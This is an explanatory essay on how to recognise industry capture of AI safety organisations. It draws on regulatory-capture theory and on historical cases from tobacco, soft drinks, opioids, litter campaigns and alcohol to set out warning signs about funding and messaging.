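# Warning signs that an AI safety organisation has been captured by industry

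## What it means for a safety organisation to be captured

Capture happens when an industry influences a body meant to serve the public, so that the body comes to serve the industry it watches. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain government regulators, such as railway commissions that sided with railways and bank supervisors that sided with banks. Capture can also happen to a safety organisation, which here means any body that claims to reduce the harm a product does. Some safety organisations are charities, some test products, some write technical standards, and some are little more than a list of promises signed by companies. Few have any legal power, so scholars' definitions of capture for regulators must be adapted to fit them.

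### Capture of regulators

Discussions of capture usually start with the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the rules then work mainly for its benefit. This challenged the assumption that governments regulate to protect the public. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk airline to start up since 1938. Stigler's most detailed example is truck weight limits. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the 48 states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where long rail journeys made trucks less of a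 threat to the railways.

Stigler's article became the founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. The article also left researchers with a bad habit, because it told them to infer a rule's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves income from someone to someone else, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some.

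Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, take up Noll's objection and set a much higher bar. They define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore supply three things:

- an account of the public interest, specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
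- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, taken with that aim, and strong enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Showing that an industry had a motive to influence a rule, or that it benefited from one, is not enough to establish capture. The industry may have gained by luck, by an official's mistake, or because the rule is a good one. Carpenter and Moss set such a high standard of proof that they can name only one American case that comes close to meeting it, the Civil Aeronautics Board, and even there they find proof of the airlines' part elusive. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, because they think false diagnoses are far more common. Engstrom (2013) makes the related point that a claim of capture always depends on a judgement about what policy would have been without the industry's influence.

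Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the arrangement. They add a type that Stigler largely ignored, corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced instead of rules that shut out their rivals.

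### Bodies that hold no legal power

Stigler's theory depends on the state's power to coerce. Industries seek the state's help because it can tax, forbid and compel. These powers let it subsidise them, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. A charity or a testing laboratory can do none of this.

A safety organisation can still offer reassurance, which industries have long valued. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. Olney argued that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He predicted that it would in time become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Carpenter and Moss warn that the letter proves nothing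 about how the commission behaved, since it records only the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter. But it describes very well what an industry might want from a watchdog, and a watchdog would not need legal force to provide it.

A private body can also matter because officials listen to it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes indirect capture, in which companies influence academics, think tanks, journalists, auditors or standards bodies, who then influence policymakers. Under the paper's definition, this is regulatory capture only if the influence reaches policymakers and policy ends up worse for the public.

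Two changes make the definition usable for private bodies. The first is to the standard they are measured against. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggested measuring a regulator against the purpose in the statutes it enforces. A private body has no such statute, but it can usually be measured against its charter or published mission. The second is to look for shifts in what the organisation studies, publishes, recommends or keeps quiet about, instead of shifts in rules or their enforcement. The definition still requires that the industry acted deliberately, and it still distinguishes degrees of capture. A weakly captured evaluator finds some real faults, while a strongly captured one does harm because its approval makes people less careful.

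### Front groups, bent bodies, selection and honest agreement

People use the word "captured" for at least four different situations, and the evidence needed for each is different.

A front group is an organisation that a company or industry creates and directs but presents as independent, like the research committee that American cigarette makers set up in the 1950s. Strictly speaking, a front group has not been captured, because it was never independent.

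In the classic case of capture, money influences the decisions of a body that is meant to be independent. The law professor James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, gives the example of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US agency that supervised savings banks and collected fees from them. It seems to have courted banks by promising light regulation. It let one of them, IndyMac, backdate an injection of capital, which made the bank look sounder than it was and spared it further restrictions.

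Selection is harder to see because nobody changes their mind. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, the philosophers of science Holman and Bruner used a formal model and the history of medicine to show that industry money can bias a research community without corrupting anyone in it. The model requires only that researchers use different methods and that the field rewards success. Suppose ten laboratories study a drug, and two of them, for honest reasons, use a measure on which the drug looks good. The manufacturer funds those two. They hire more people, publish more and train more students, and after some years most of the literature uses that measure. Holman and Bruner add that independent funding can make matters worse unless it comes with further restrictions. A plausible reason is that a neutral funder who rewards past success will pick the same laboratories that industry money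 made successful.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that AI companies support people who already share their convictions, "rather than paying them to change their view". Other interviewees said this support includes seats on advisory boards, endowed professorships and paid relief from teaching.

A safety organisation can also side with a company out of honest agreement, because the company is right. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on a credit card. During the case, the federal bank regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which put Citibank under South Dakota's laxer law, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. Although this looks like a favour to a bank, Kwak, a critic of the decision, grants that the regulator might have reached its position simply by reading the statute, and that one could argue in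 good faith that uniform rules make credit cheaper.

The four kinds of organisation differ in what would have happened without the industry's money. The front group would not exist, and the bent body would behave differently. The selected body would hold the same opinions but have fewer staff and a smaller audience, while the body that honestly agrees would carry on as before. Outsiders can seldom test this, but the comparison shows why the sincerity of an organisation's staff is weak evidence against capture, since people whom a funder chose for their views are sincere.

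### Cultural capture

An industry can influence an organisation without giving it money. Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for cases in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does. He argues that this can happen because people trust those they regard as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people they know socially. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but actually more or less at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

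Kwak also points to the movement of staff in finance, where 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. In an anecdote from 2010, a team setting up the new US consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. An employee of the bank's own regulator was also in the room, and when a bank executive mistook this person for a member of the team, the person answered, "No, I'm one of you."

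All this is only suggestive, as Kwak acknowledges. Kwak concedes in the chapter that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe, and again grants critics this point in full in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). Carpenter and Moss, however, do not call it capture at all if officials drift towards an industry's outlook without any company having set out to bring that about.

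The idea is still worth considering for AI bodies because the conditions for it are present. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, one expert pointed out that AI auditors attend and speak at the same policy and standards events as the companies. Another recalled talking with a small group at an AI ethics conference who were all very critical of corporate influence. When the expert asked how many had ever had ties to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, a large share said they had.

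### Two studies of influence on AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, gives three reasons to expect capture in AI: the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The paper offers these reasons partly as a warning against hasty regulation, which is a common use of the idea. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* examines how people use the accusation, and notes that scholars have failed to find an objective test of capture. Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies that complain of capture in AI are sincere.

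Their own study is now mainly of historical interest because its interviews took place in January and February 2024, when no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews with people from government, universities and research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industries exert influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. The table gives the six most common answers and three rare ones.

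| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately, host dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund laboratories and posts, provide scarce computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their models or release only favourable ones | 9 |
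| Cultural capture through status | Benefit from deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for sponsored content, co-host media events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to candidates, or prestige such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |

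Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, it relied on people the researchers could reach, and the prepared list probably shaped the answers. The counts show which channels informed people were worried about in early 2024, but not how much policy changed.

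In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without doing anything meaningful about it. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

The total of 249 depends heavily on who picked the articles. Twenty-five of the 100 articles came from a pool that the researchers had gathered because the stories concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second. Two people read each article, and before they discussed their differences, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only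 21 articles and had none in common in 35. Some of the categories would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test, because a company that ignores copyright law does not influence a regulator by doing so.

Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but state that they did not measure its extent or its causes. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that journalists often report conduct of a kind that has led to capture elsewhere. News articles and expert opinion can establish that people allege influence, but not that a decision would have gone the other way without it.

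### Which AI bodies, and how to judge them

The AI bodies in question all have some relationship with the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Nonprofits research the dangers of AI or campaign about them, usually with donated money. Outside evaluators test a company's models or review its safety claims, and depend on the company for access. Advocacy groups press for or against laws, and some receive money from AI companies and their investors. The companies use industry forums to agree on good practice, and their engineers sit on standards committees, where they help write technical rules that governments may later adopt. Voluntary commitments, such as those the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, are public promises that no law requires and no regulator enforces.

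Internal letters, sworn testimony or a long run of results would settle whether industry has captured an AI safety organisation, but the public has these for almost none of them. It does have them for several older industries, because courts forced companies to hand over their files, former insiders talked, and researchers could compare what a body had promised with what happened afterwards. The method is therefore to start with those cases, note which features of funding, messages and lobbying an outsider could have seen at the time, and look for them in AI. There are nine such warning signs. An honest body can show several of them, so they have to be weighed against evidence that a captured body would be unlikely to produce, such as a published finding that costs its funder money.

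## Checking the funding: tobacco, soft drinks and opioids

Three of the nine warning signs concern money. They are a good place to start, because payments usually leave records.

1. The funder hides its role from the public or from the organisation's partners.
2. The funder can stop the money after an unwelcome finding.
3. The funder chooses the questions, the people or the wording.

Some industry-funded bodies did their job, so taking industry money is not a warning sign in itself. Whether it is one depends on what the funder could do with its money and whether outsiders could tell. The best evidence comes from makers of cigarettes, soft drinks and prescription painkillers, because lawsuits, freedom of information requests and a senator's inquiry exposed their private dealings.

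### The tobacco research council

By late 1953, at least five published studies of patients and populations had linked smoking to lung cancer. That December, the presidents of five American cigarette companies met in New York to plan a response, and they jointly hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), an appeal ruling summarising evidence from a later trial, the companies agreed that none of them would advertise its cigarettes as safer than a rival's. In a planning memo, the firm ruled out any claim that filters or better tobacco made a brand less likely to cause "you-know-what".

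*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the head of the firm, John W. Hill, also persuaded the presidents that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. In it they said nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer, and they promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They publicly held this position for more than forty years, while privately acknowledging that smoking causes disease.

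The companies chose the committee's members and put their own executives on its board. A Scientific Advisory Board of outside scientists judged the grant applications, and the scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once run the country's main cancer charity. Little's deputy, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of a foundation that sugar companies created in 1943 to fund research supporting their position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

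Anyone who read the advertisement could tell who was funding the committee, because its name included "Tobacco Industry". In 1964 it became the Council for Tobacco Research, a name that made the industry's role slightly less obvious. But outsiders had no way of knowing about the "special projects", which the council funded without consulting its scientific board.

According to SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*, a wiki page that reproduces findings from the trial judge's opinion, the companies' chief lawyers and several outside law firms decided which of these projects to fund. They wanted friendly witnesses for lawsuits and congressional hearings, and studies that the industry could cite in public. Between 1966 and October 1990 the companies paid about $18.3 million into the fund, nearly two thirds of it from Philip Morris and Reynolds. PBS Frontline's *Act III, Scene 3* cites one project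 from the files that had a budget of $855,000 for measuring exposure to tobacco smoke in the air. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (1997) repeated an earlier ruling that the companies had selected such projects to further the industry's economic interests.

The companies hid their role in this work. When the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations and lobbying body, quoted the scientists in press releases, it presented them as independent and left out who had paid them. After a meeting in January 1978, the lawyers involved had instructions to discuss a related account by telephone, never in writing. The companies could read papers before the scientists submitted them to journals or regulators, which gave them influence over the wording, and they had some say in what the scientists published.

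Tobacco executives feared that their own research on second-hand smoke would produce unwelcome results, so they created the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose name did not mention tobacco. In the 1980s British American Tobacco secretly wrote reports on advertising bans that appeared under the names of an advertising association and an academic, J. J. Boddewyn. According to *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, Boddewyn disclosed no personal tie to the industry in the 1983 and 1986 reports.

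The best-known example of a threat to cut funding involves Freddy Homburger, whose laboratory exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke under a council contract in the early 1970s. Some of the hamsters developed cancer of the larynx. Homburger said that people from the council pressed him to take the word "cancer" out of his paper and warned him that he would get no more money if he didn't. The funding did end. Homburger had a grievance, so there is reason for some caution about his testimony, but the danger was clear without it because the tobacco companies were the council's only source of income and could close it whenever they liked.

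The companies had to dissolve the council under a 1998 settlement with the American states. In 1999 the federal government sued them under a racketeering law, and the trial, which began in 2004, lasted nine months and produced almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, ruled that the companies had run an illegal enterprise to defraud smokers, including by lying about disease and addiction and suppressing research. The government failed to prove its claim that they had deliberately held back less hazardous designs.

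The D.C. Circuit upheld most of this in 2009, but ordered the lower court to dismiss the council and the Tobacco Institute, which by then existed only to wind up their affairs. The surviving judgment is therefore against the manufacturers and covers how they used the council. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that Kessler also barred the manufacturers from rebuilding the council in any form.

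### How sound research served delay

Much of the research the scientific board approved was real science, done by people who did not like cigarettes. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed 77 scientists who held council grants in 1989, and more than 90% believed that smoking was an addiction that caused serious and often fatal diseases.

The companies still benefited from their work. A biologist who studies how cells turn cancerous is not testing whether cigarettes kill people, so the results are unlikely to embarrass a cigarette maker. In *Haines v. Liggett Group*, the plaintiff presented evidence that the research the council publicised focused mainly on causes other than smoking. While the grants continued, the companies could also cite them when telling the public that more research was needed.

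SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* argues that the council did not need to interfere with its grantees because it picked scientists who were friendly to the industry and dependent on its grants. The survey suggests that the scientists did not have to be friendly, as long as the council chose the questions. Holman and Bruner's model of selection is similar, except that the funder picks among research methods.

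The choice of questions is the hardest funding sign to judge from published work, because each paper may be sound while the bias is in what the organisation never studies. An outsider has to compare its list of projects with the questions whose answers could hurt its funder most.

### Coca-Cola and the Global Energy Balance Network

In 2014 a group of university scientists launched the Global Energy Balance Network to promote the idea that people stay at a healthy weight by matching the calories they eat to those they burn. The idea is true but incomplete, and the network's leaders stressed exercise much more than diet. One of them said there was "really virtually no compelling evidence" that fast food and sugary drinks contribute to obesity.

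In August 2015 the New York Times reported that Coca-Cola had given $1.5 million to start the Global Energy Balance Network, and that the network's website had not at first mentioned the company, although Coca-Cola had registered the web address. That November the University of Colorado returned $1 million to Coca-Cola, and the network closed within weeks.

*Science organisations and Coca-Cola’s ‘war’ with the public health community* examines Coca-Cola's internal proposal for the network. Parts of the proposal resemble an ordinary research plan and discuss collaboration to reduce obesity. But the company also wanted a "weapon" to "change the conversation" about obesity in what it saw as a war with the public health community, and it planned to portray the network as an "honest broker". *Public Meets Private* names Rhona Applebaum, then Coca-Cola's chief science and health officer, as an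 architect of the network.

Applebaum's emails also show that Coca-Cola helped choose conference topics. In 2012 the company sponsored panels at an international congress on physical activity and public health. *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* quotes a memo, written for the researchers Coca-Cola sponsored, in which the company said it had no role in their choice of topics. But according to the emails, Applebaum helped choose topics for both the 2012 and the 2014 congress. *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* reproduces another email, in which Applebaum told scientists that the company had no part in designing its two panels "other than suggesting a topic area". The panels dealt with sedentary behaviour and with the future of physical activity policy and research. Suggesting a topic was probably enough to keep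 the discussion away from sugar.

Coca-Cola also funded the congress indirectly. The main sponsor in 2012 was the Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, which gave $100,000. Coca-Cola had set up the institute in 2004, and Applebaum ran it while working for the company. The same study found that Coca-Cola had supported sixty conferences through other organisations. Most of these disclosed some affiliation with Coca-Cola, but they did not always make clear how large or close the relationship was. A partner who checked only whether a disclosure existed could have missed the extent of the relationship.

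*Evaluating industry attempts to influence public health* analyses 19 email chains from September 2014 to June 2015. Most correspondents belonged to the network, to university health departments or to the International Life Sciences Institute, which former Coca-Cola executives had founded. They discussed how to get World Health Organization representatives to oppose sugar taxes and arranged private meetings with state legislators.

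The documents are strong evidence of what Coca-Cola intended and concealed, but much weaker evidence that the money changed anyone's mind. Some of the network's leaders had studied exercise for decades, so Coca-Cola may simply have found scientists whose honest interests suited it. The emails are also a partial sample. The group that obtained them, U.S. Right to Know, campaigns against food companies, and freedom of information laws cover public universities but not the company's own files.

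### Opioid makers and patient groups

In February 2018 Claire McCaskill, a Democratic senator from Missouri, published a report on opioid makers' payments to outside groups. Five companies, including Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, gave nearly $9 million to 14 patient groups and professional societies between 2012 and 2017. The largest recipient, the U.S. Pain Foundation, got about $2.9 million. Doctors connected with the groups received at least another $1.6 million. The Associated Press' *Opioid Makers Gave $10M To Advocacy Groups Amid Epidemic* (2018) gives a larger total because it includes the payments to doctors.

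Several of the groups had taken positions that suited the companies. Some issued guidelines that played down the risk of addiction. Some lobbied against state limits on prescribing, or criticised the 2016 guideline in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to be much more cautious with opioids for chronic pain.

Some of the companies replied that they had set no conditions on the money and had not forced anyone to promote their painkillers. This may well be true. If a company funds a group because the group already wants wider access to painkillers, it doesn't need to set conditions, and the group's staff can work out what might endanger next year's grant.

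Part of what the groups said also has an innocent explanation. People in severe pain have their own reasons to oppose limits on painkillers. Some doctors applied the 2016 guideline so rigidly that they cut patients off, and in 2022 the CDC issued a more flexible version, so the critics were at least partly right. McCaskill's report established that the companies paid the groups and that the groups' messages helped the companies. To find out how the money affected those messages, someone would have to compare these groups with similar ones that took none.

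### How far funding predicts conclusions

Medical researchers have made that kind of comparison many times, mostly for studies and articles rather than whole organisations. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 written by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

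Barnes and Bero then checked whether something else could explain the difference. A review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status did not predict its conclusion. Only industry ties did, with an odds ratio of 88.4. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* wrongly reported this as "88 times more likely". An odds ratio compares odds, here roughly 29 to 2 against 10 to 65. Reviewers with industry ties were about seven times as likely to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful. The odds ratio is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two reviews by industry-linked authors did not reach that conclusion.

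A gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance. The industry could have changed the authors' opinions, or it could have chosen authors who already agreed with it.

For drugs and medical devices the effect is much smaller. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research. Bero co-authored this study too. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials compared in those papers at more than 8,000. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer found the product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 independent studies found a drug effective, we would expect about 64 in 100 company studies to do so. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions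 1.34 times as often (interval 1.19 to 1.51).

The company studies did not look worse on the usual checks for bias, and they had better blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). According to Medical Xpress (2017), the reviewers said a sponsor could affect the outcome in other ways, by framing the question, choosing the design, leaving out bad results or putting a favourable "spin" on the conclusions.

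Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings. Their data don't establish causation, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. Companies may prefer to pay for trials of products that already look promising, in which case some of the difference reflects better products rather than bias. The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

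Some researchers have looked for the link and not found it. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that, in surgery, five studies had found a link and six had not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients, and reports no significant association. But 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials in that sample (80%) had positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 independently funded trials (64%). The ratio is about 1.26, very close to the Cochrane result, but 11 independently funded trials are too few to establish a difference of that size.

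A later Cochrane review, *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019), compared reviews whose authors or funders had a financial interest with reviews that had none. Those with a financial interest reached favourable conclusions about twice as often (a ratio of 1.98, with an interval from 1.26 to 3.11), but the limited evidence on numerical results showed no clear difference. The earlier Cochrane review similarly found that conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies than in others. An outsider can apply this by reading an organisation's data before its summary and checking whether the summary follows from the data.

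The effect also seems to be larger where authors have more freedom. A drug trial follows a written plan and may have to satisfy a regulator, whereas someone writing a review or commentary chooses what to include and how to put it. UCSF (2019) describes a study of 826 articles on tobacco harm reduction, which means moving smokers to less dangerous nicotine products. Articles with industry support were much more likely to favour harm reduction, and most of the favourable articles were letters, commentaries and reviews with no original data. Many safety organisations publish mainly reports, advice and opinion, so the modest figures for drug trials probably understate the risk for them.

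### Which records to check

A funding check can start with the organisation's own accounts. American nonprofits file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read. It lists income, board members and senior salaries, but the public version of a charity's return usually leaves out donors' names, so it helps to search donors' records too. Private foundations must list the grants they make, and trade associations must list most grants above $5,000. Some funders also publish a database of their grants, including Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

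These returns don't show payments that a company makes directly to a nonprofit. American drug makers have to report their payments to doctors in a federal database, but not their payments to patient groups, so McCaskill had to ask the companies for those figures. Tax returns also often become available only a year or more after the money moved.

| Warning sign | Records to check | What they can miss |
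|---|---|---|
| The funder hides its role | Tax returns of the organisation and its likely donors, grant databases, disclosure statements, website registration | Direct company payments, anonymous donors, money that passes through another body |
| The funder can stop the money | Several years of accounts, length of grants, termination clauses in contracts | Private warnings, and staff who avoid trouble before anyone warns them |
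| The funder chooses questions, people or wording | Contracts, board lists, published study plans, emails from public universities | Topics that nobody proposed, edits made by telephone, people selected for their views |

Disclosure statements are the easiest of these records to find and perhaps the least reliable. Three quarters of the passive-smoking reviews did not disclose who had funded them, according to the BMJ. The harm reduction study counted only declared funding, so it probably missed some industry ties. Scimex's *Tobacco industry-backed research is still being published* reports that journals that want to refuse tobacco money have trouble recognising it, because it may come through front groups or through drug and health technology companies owned by tobacco firms. A disclosure that names an unfamiliar institute should prompt a second search to find out who funds that institute.

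A funder has more power over an organisation when it provides a large share of the income and its support runs out soon. An organisation that gets 70% of its budget from one company, in one-year grants, is vulnerable even if the company has never complained. One with several unrelated donors and a year's reserves can survive losing any one donor.

Contracts are the best evidence of control over questions and wording, but few organisations publish them. *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Devji and Busse, 2017) reports that agreements letting sponsors restrict what academic authors publish are common in medicine. If a public university or agency signed the contract, a freedom of information request may produce it. Otherwise the only way is to ask the organisation for the clauses that set out who approves the research plan, who sees a draft and for how long, whether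 the funder can delay or block publication, and whether it can end the agreement without giving a reason. A refusal doesn't show capture, since many honest organisations sign confidentiality terms, but it leaves the organisation's independence unverified.

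## Checking the messages: litter, alcohol and plastic

An organisation can keep its contracts private, but its messages have no effect unless it publishes them. Three more of the warning signs appear in those messages.

4. Responsibility for the harm moves from the product to the people who use it.
5. The organisation says that rules need more research first, and never says how much would be enough.
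6. The harm that would cost the funder most is missing or blurred.

For decades, cigarette makers called for more research. Makers of packaging, alcohol and plastics usually admitted there was a problem but described it in a way that suited them, which is harder to notice.

### Keep America Beautiful

In the 1950s American drinks companies were moving from returnable bottles to throwaway cans and bottles. In 1953 packaging and drinks companies joined civic groups and government agencies to found Keep America Beautiful, a nonprofit that campaigned against litter. The Advertising Council, which produces public service campaigns, helped with the group's advertisements. According to Dunaway (2015), whose history *Seeing Green* draws on the council's archives, the council acknowledged the growing number of throwaway containers but called "individual thoughtlessness" the main cause of litter.

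The group's best-known advertisement appeared in 1971. An actor in Native American dress paddles a canoe into polluted water, walks to a busy road, and sheds a tear when a passenger throws a bag of rubbish at his feet. A narrator says, "People start pollution. People can stop it." The advertising agency Marsteller had volunteered for the campaign. One of its vice-presidents complained to the Ad Council that Americans "considered everyone else but themselves as polluters", and wanted to show that "polluters are people", whether "in industry or on a picnic". The vice-president did not exempt industry, but the culprit in the film is a careless passenger, and nothing in it suggests that companies could go back to refilling bottles.

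Few viewers knew who was paying. Gardiner reports in *Inside Plastic Executives’ Late-20th-Century Campaign to Blame Consumers for Their Industry’s Waste* that the sponsors included Coca-Cola, Pepsi and Philip Morris, and that they did not publicise their involvement.

Many environmentalists wanted deposit laws, under which customers pay a few cents extra for each bottle or can and get the money back when they return it. Drinks companies then have to deal with their own empties. Oregon passed the first such state law in 1971. Gardiner cites an analysis that found roadside litter had fallen by 35% a year after the law took effect.

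*Keeping America Befuddled* (2006), a history by the Container Recycling Institute, which favours deposit laws, gives the fullest account of how Keep America Beautiful responded. In 1974 Keep America Beautiful's president, Roger Powers, testified against a deposit bill in California. Some members of its advisory committee, which included environmental groups, threatened to quit, and Keep America Beautiful agreed to take no position on such laws. The next year it launched a community clean-up programme that the brewers' trade association had developed. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in a memo that the programme "tends to abort any local efforts to institute beverage container deposit systems".

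In July 1976 William May, the chairman of the American Can Company, told a Keep America Beautiful board meeting that supporters of deposit laws were "Communists". He called for a total mobilisation against four deposit referendums due that November. The EPA resigned from the board in August, and by October more than a dozen groups had left, including the Sierra Club and the National Audubon Society. Voters in Michigan and Maine still approved deposit laws.

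### How the story has grown

Writers often say that companies created Keep America Beautiful to stop deposit laws. Gardiner presents its founding as a response to a Vermont law against throwaway beer containers, and the historian Bart Elmore gives a similar explanation in *Cashing In*, from the radio programme BackStory. The timing fits, since Vermont acted in 1953 or 1954, but that doesn't show what the founders intended. Keep America Beautiful's *Key Milestones in Our History* describes a meeting at a New York hotel in October 1953 that brought together the Boy Scouts, garden clubs, highway departments and the packaging industry. It does not mention deposit laws, even for the 1970s, so neither account of the founding is neutral. Dunaway gives a different founding year, 1951.

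Poster House's *Pollution*, a museum note, also attributes May's insult to Keep America Beautiful as a whole, saying that the organisation called environmental activists communists "in its early years". In the Container Recycling Institute's account, May, a company chairman, called supporters of deposit laws communists more than twenty years after the organisation was founded.

The account of the agency's aim for the 1971 advertisement rests on archival records, and the EPA memo is specific enough to check. The 1974 testimony is the most telling event, if the institute reports it correctly, because an organisation that existed to reduce litter opposed the kind of law that seemed to have cut litter by about a third in Oregon. Anyone following the California bill could have noticed this at the time without seeing internal documents.

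### How alcohol-industry bodies describe cancer

The International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified alcohol as a proven cause of cancer since 1988. The World Cancer Research Fund states in its *PPA Alcohol Statement* (2024) that no level of drinking is free of cancer risk. Meanwhile, drinks companies fund organisations that promote "responsible drinking" and give health advice to the public.

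Petticrew, Maani Hessari and colleagues (2018), in *How alcohol industry organisations mislead the public about alcohol and cancer*, examined what 27 industry bodies, including some of the companies themselves, published about cancer in 2016. One website was inaccessible, which left 26. The researchers extracted every passage on cancer, sorted the passages under 15 codes, and grouped the codes into three strategies:

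- **Denial or omission.** Diageo's DrinkIQ site listed liver cirrhosis and brain damage among the effects of alcohol but did not mention cancer.
- **Distortion.** Twelve bodies said or implied that only heavy or binge drinkers run a risk of some common cancers, although the risk of several, including breast cancer, begins to rise at low levels of drinking.
- **Distraction.** The Portman Group, a British industry body, stressed that "the vast majority of cancer types" have no link with alcohol. The types that do include breast and bowel cancer, two of the most common.

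Petticrew and colleagues judged that 24 of the 26 websites left out or misrepresented important evidence. Twenty-one bodies gave no information or misleading information about breast cancer, and 22 did so about bowel cancer.

The total of 24 is uncertain. Two researchers coded the quotations independently, and their agreement was only 0.4 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The 24 also appear to include an American foundation whose site dealt only with drink-driving and so had an obvious reason to leave out cancer. The study also had no comparison group, so it could not show how often independent health websites had the same gaps.

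Lincoln Daily News' *Drinks industry distorts alcohol cancer risk* reports that the Distilled Spirits Council, an American trade association, called the study "highly selective" and accused the researchers of "anti-alcohol biases". Larsen, Wallace and colleagues gave a more specific reply in *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website* (2018). They advise Drinkaware, a British charity funded by the drinks industry, or run its research. Petticrew and colleagues had quoted a Drinkaware paragraph about age, family history and hormones, and said it failed to acknowledge the independent risk from alcohol. But earlier on the same page, the charity had written that there was "good evidence to suggest that alcohol increases the risk of developing breast cancer" and put the increase at 7–12% for every 10 grams of alcohol a day. The advisers were right about this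 page, though their reply covers only Drinkaware.

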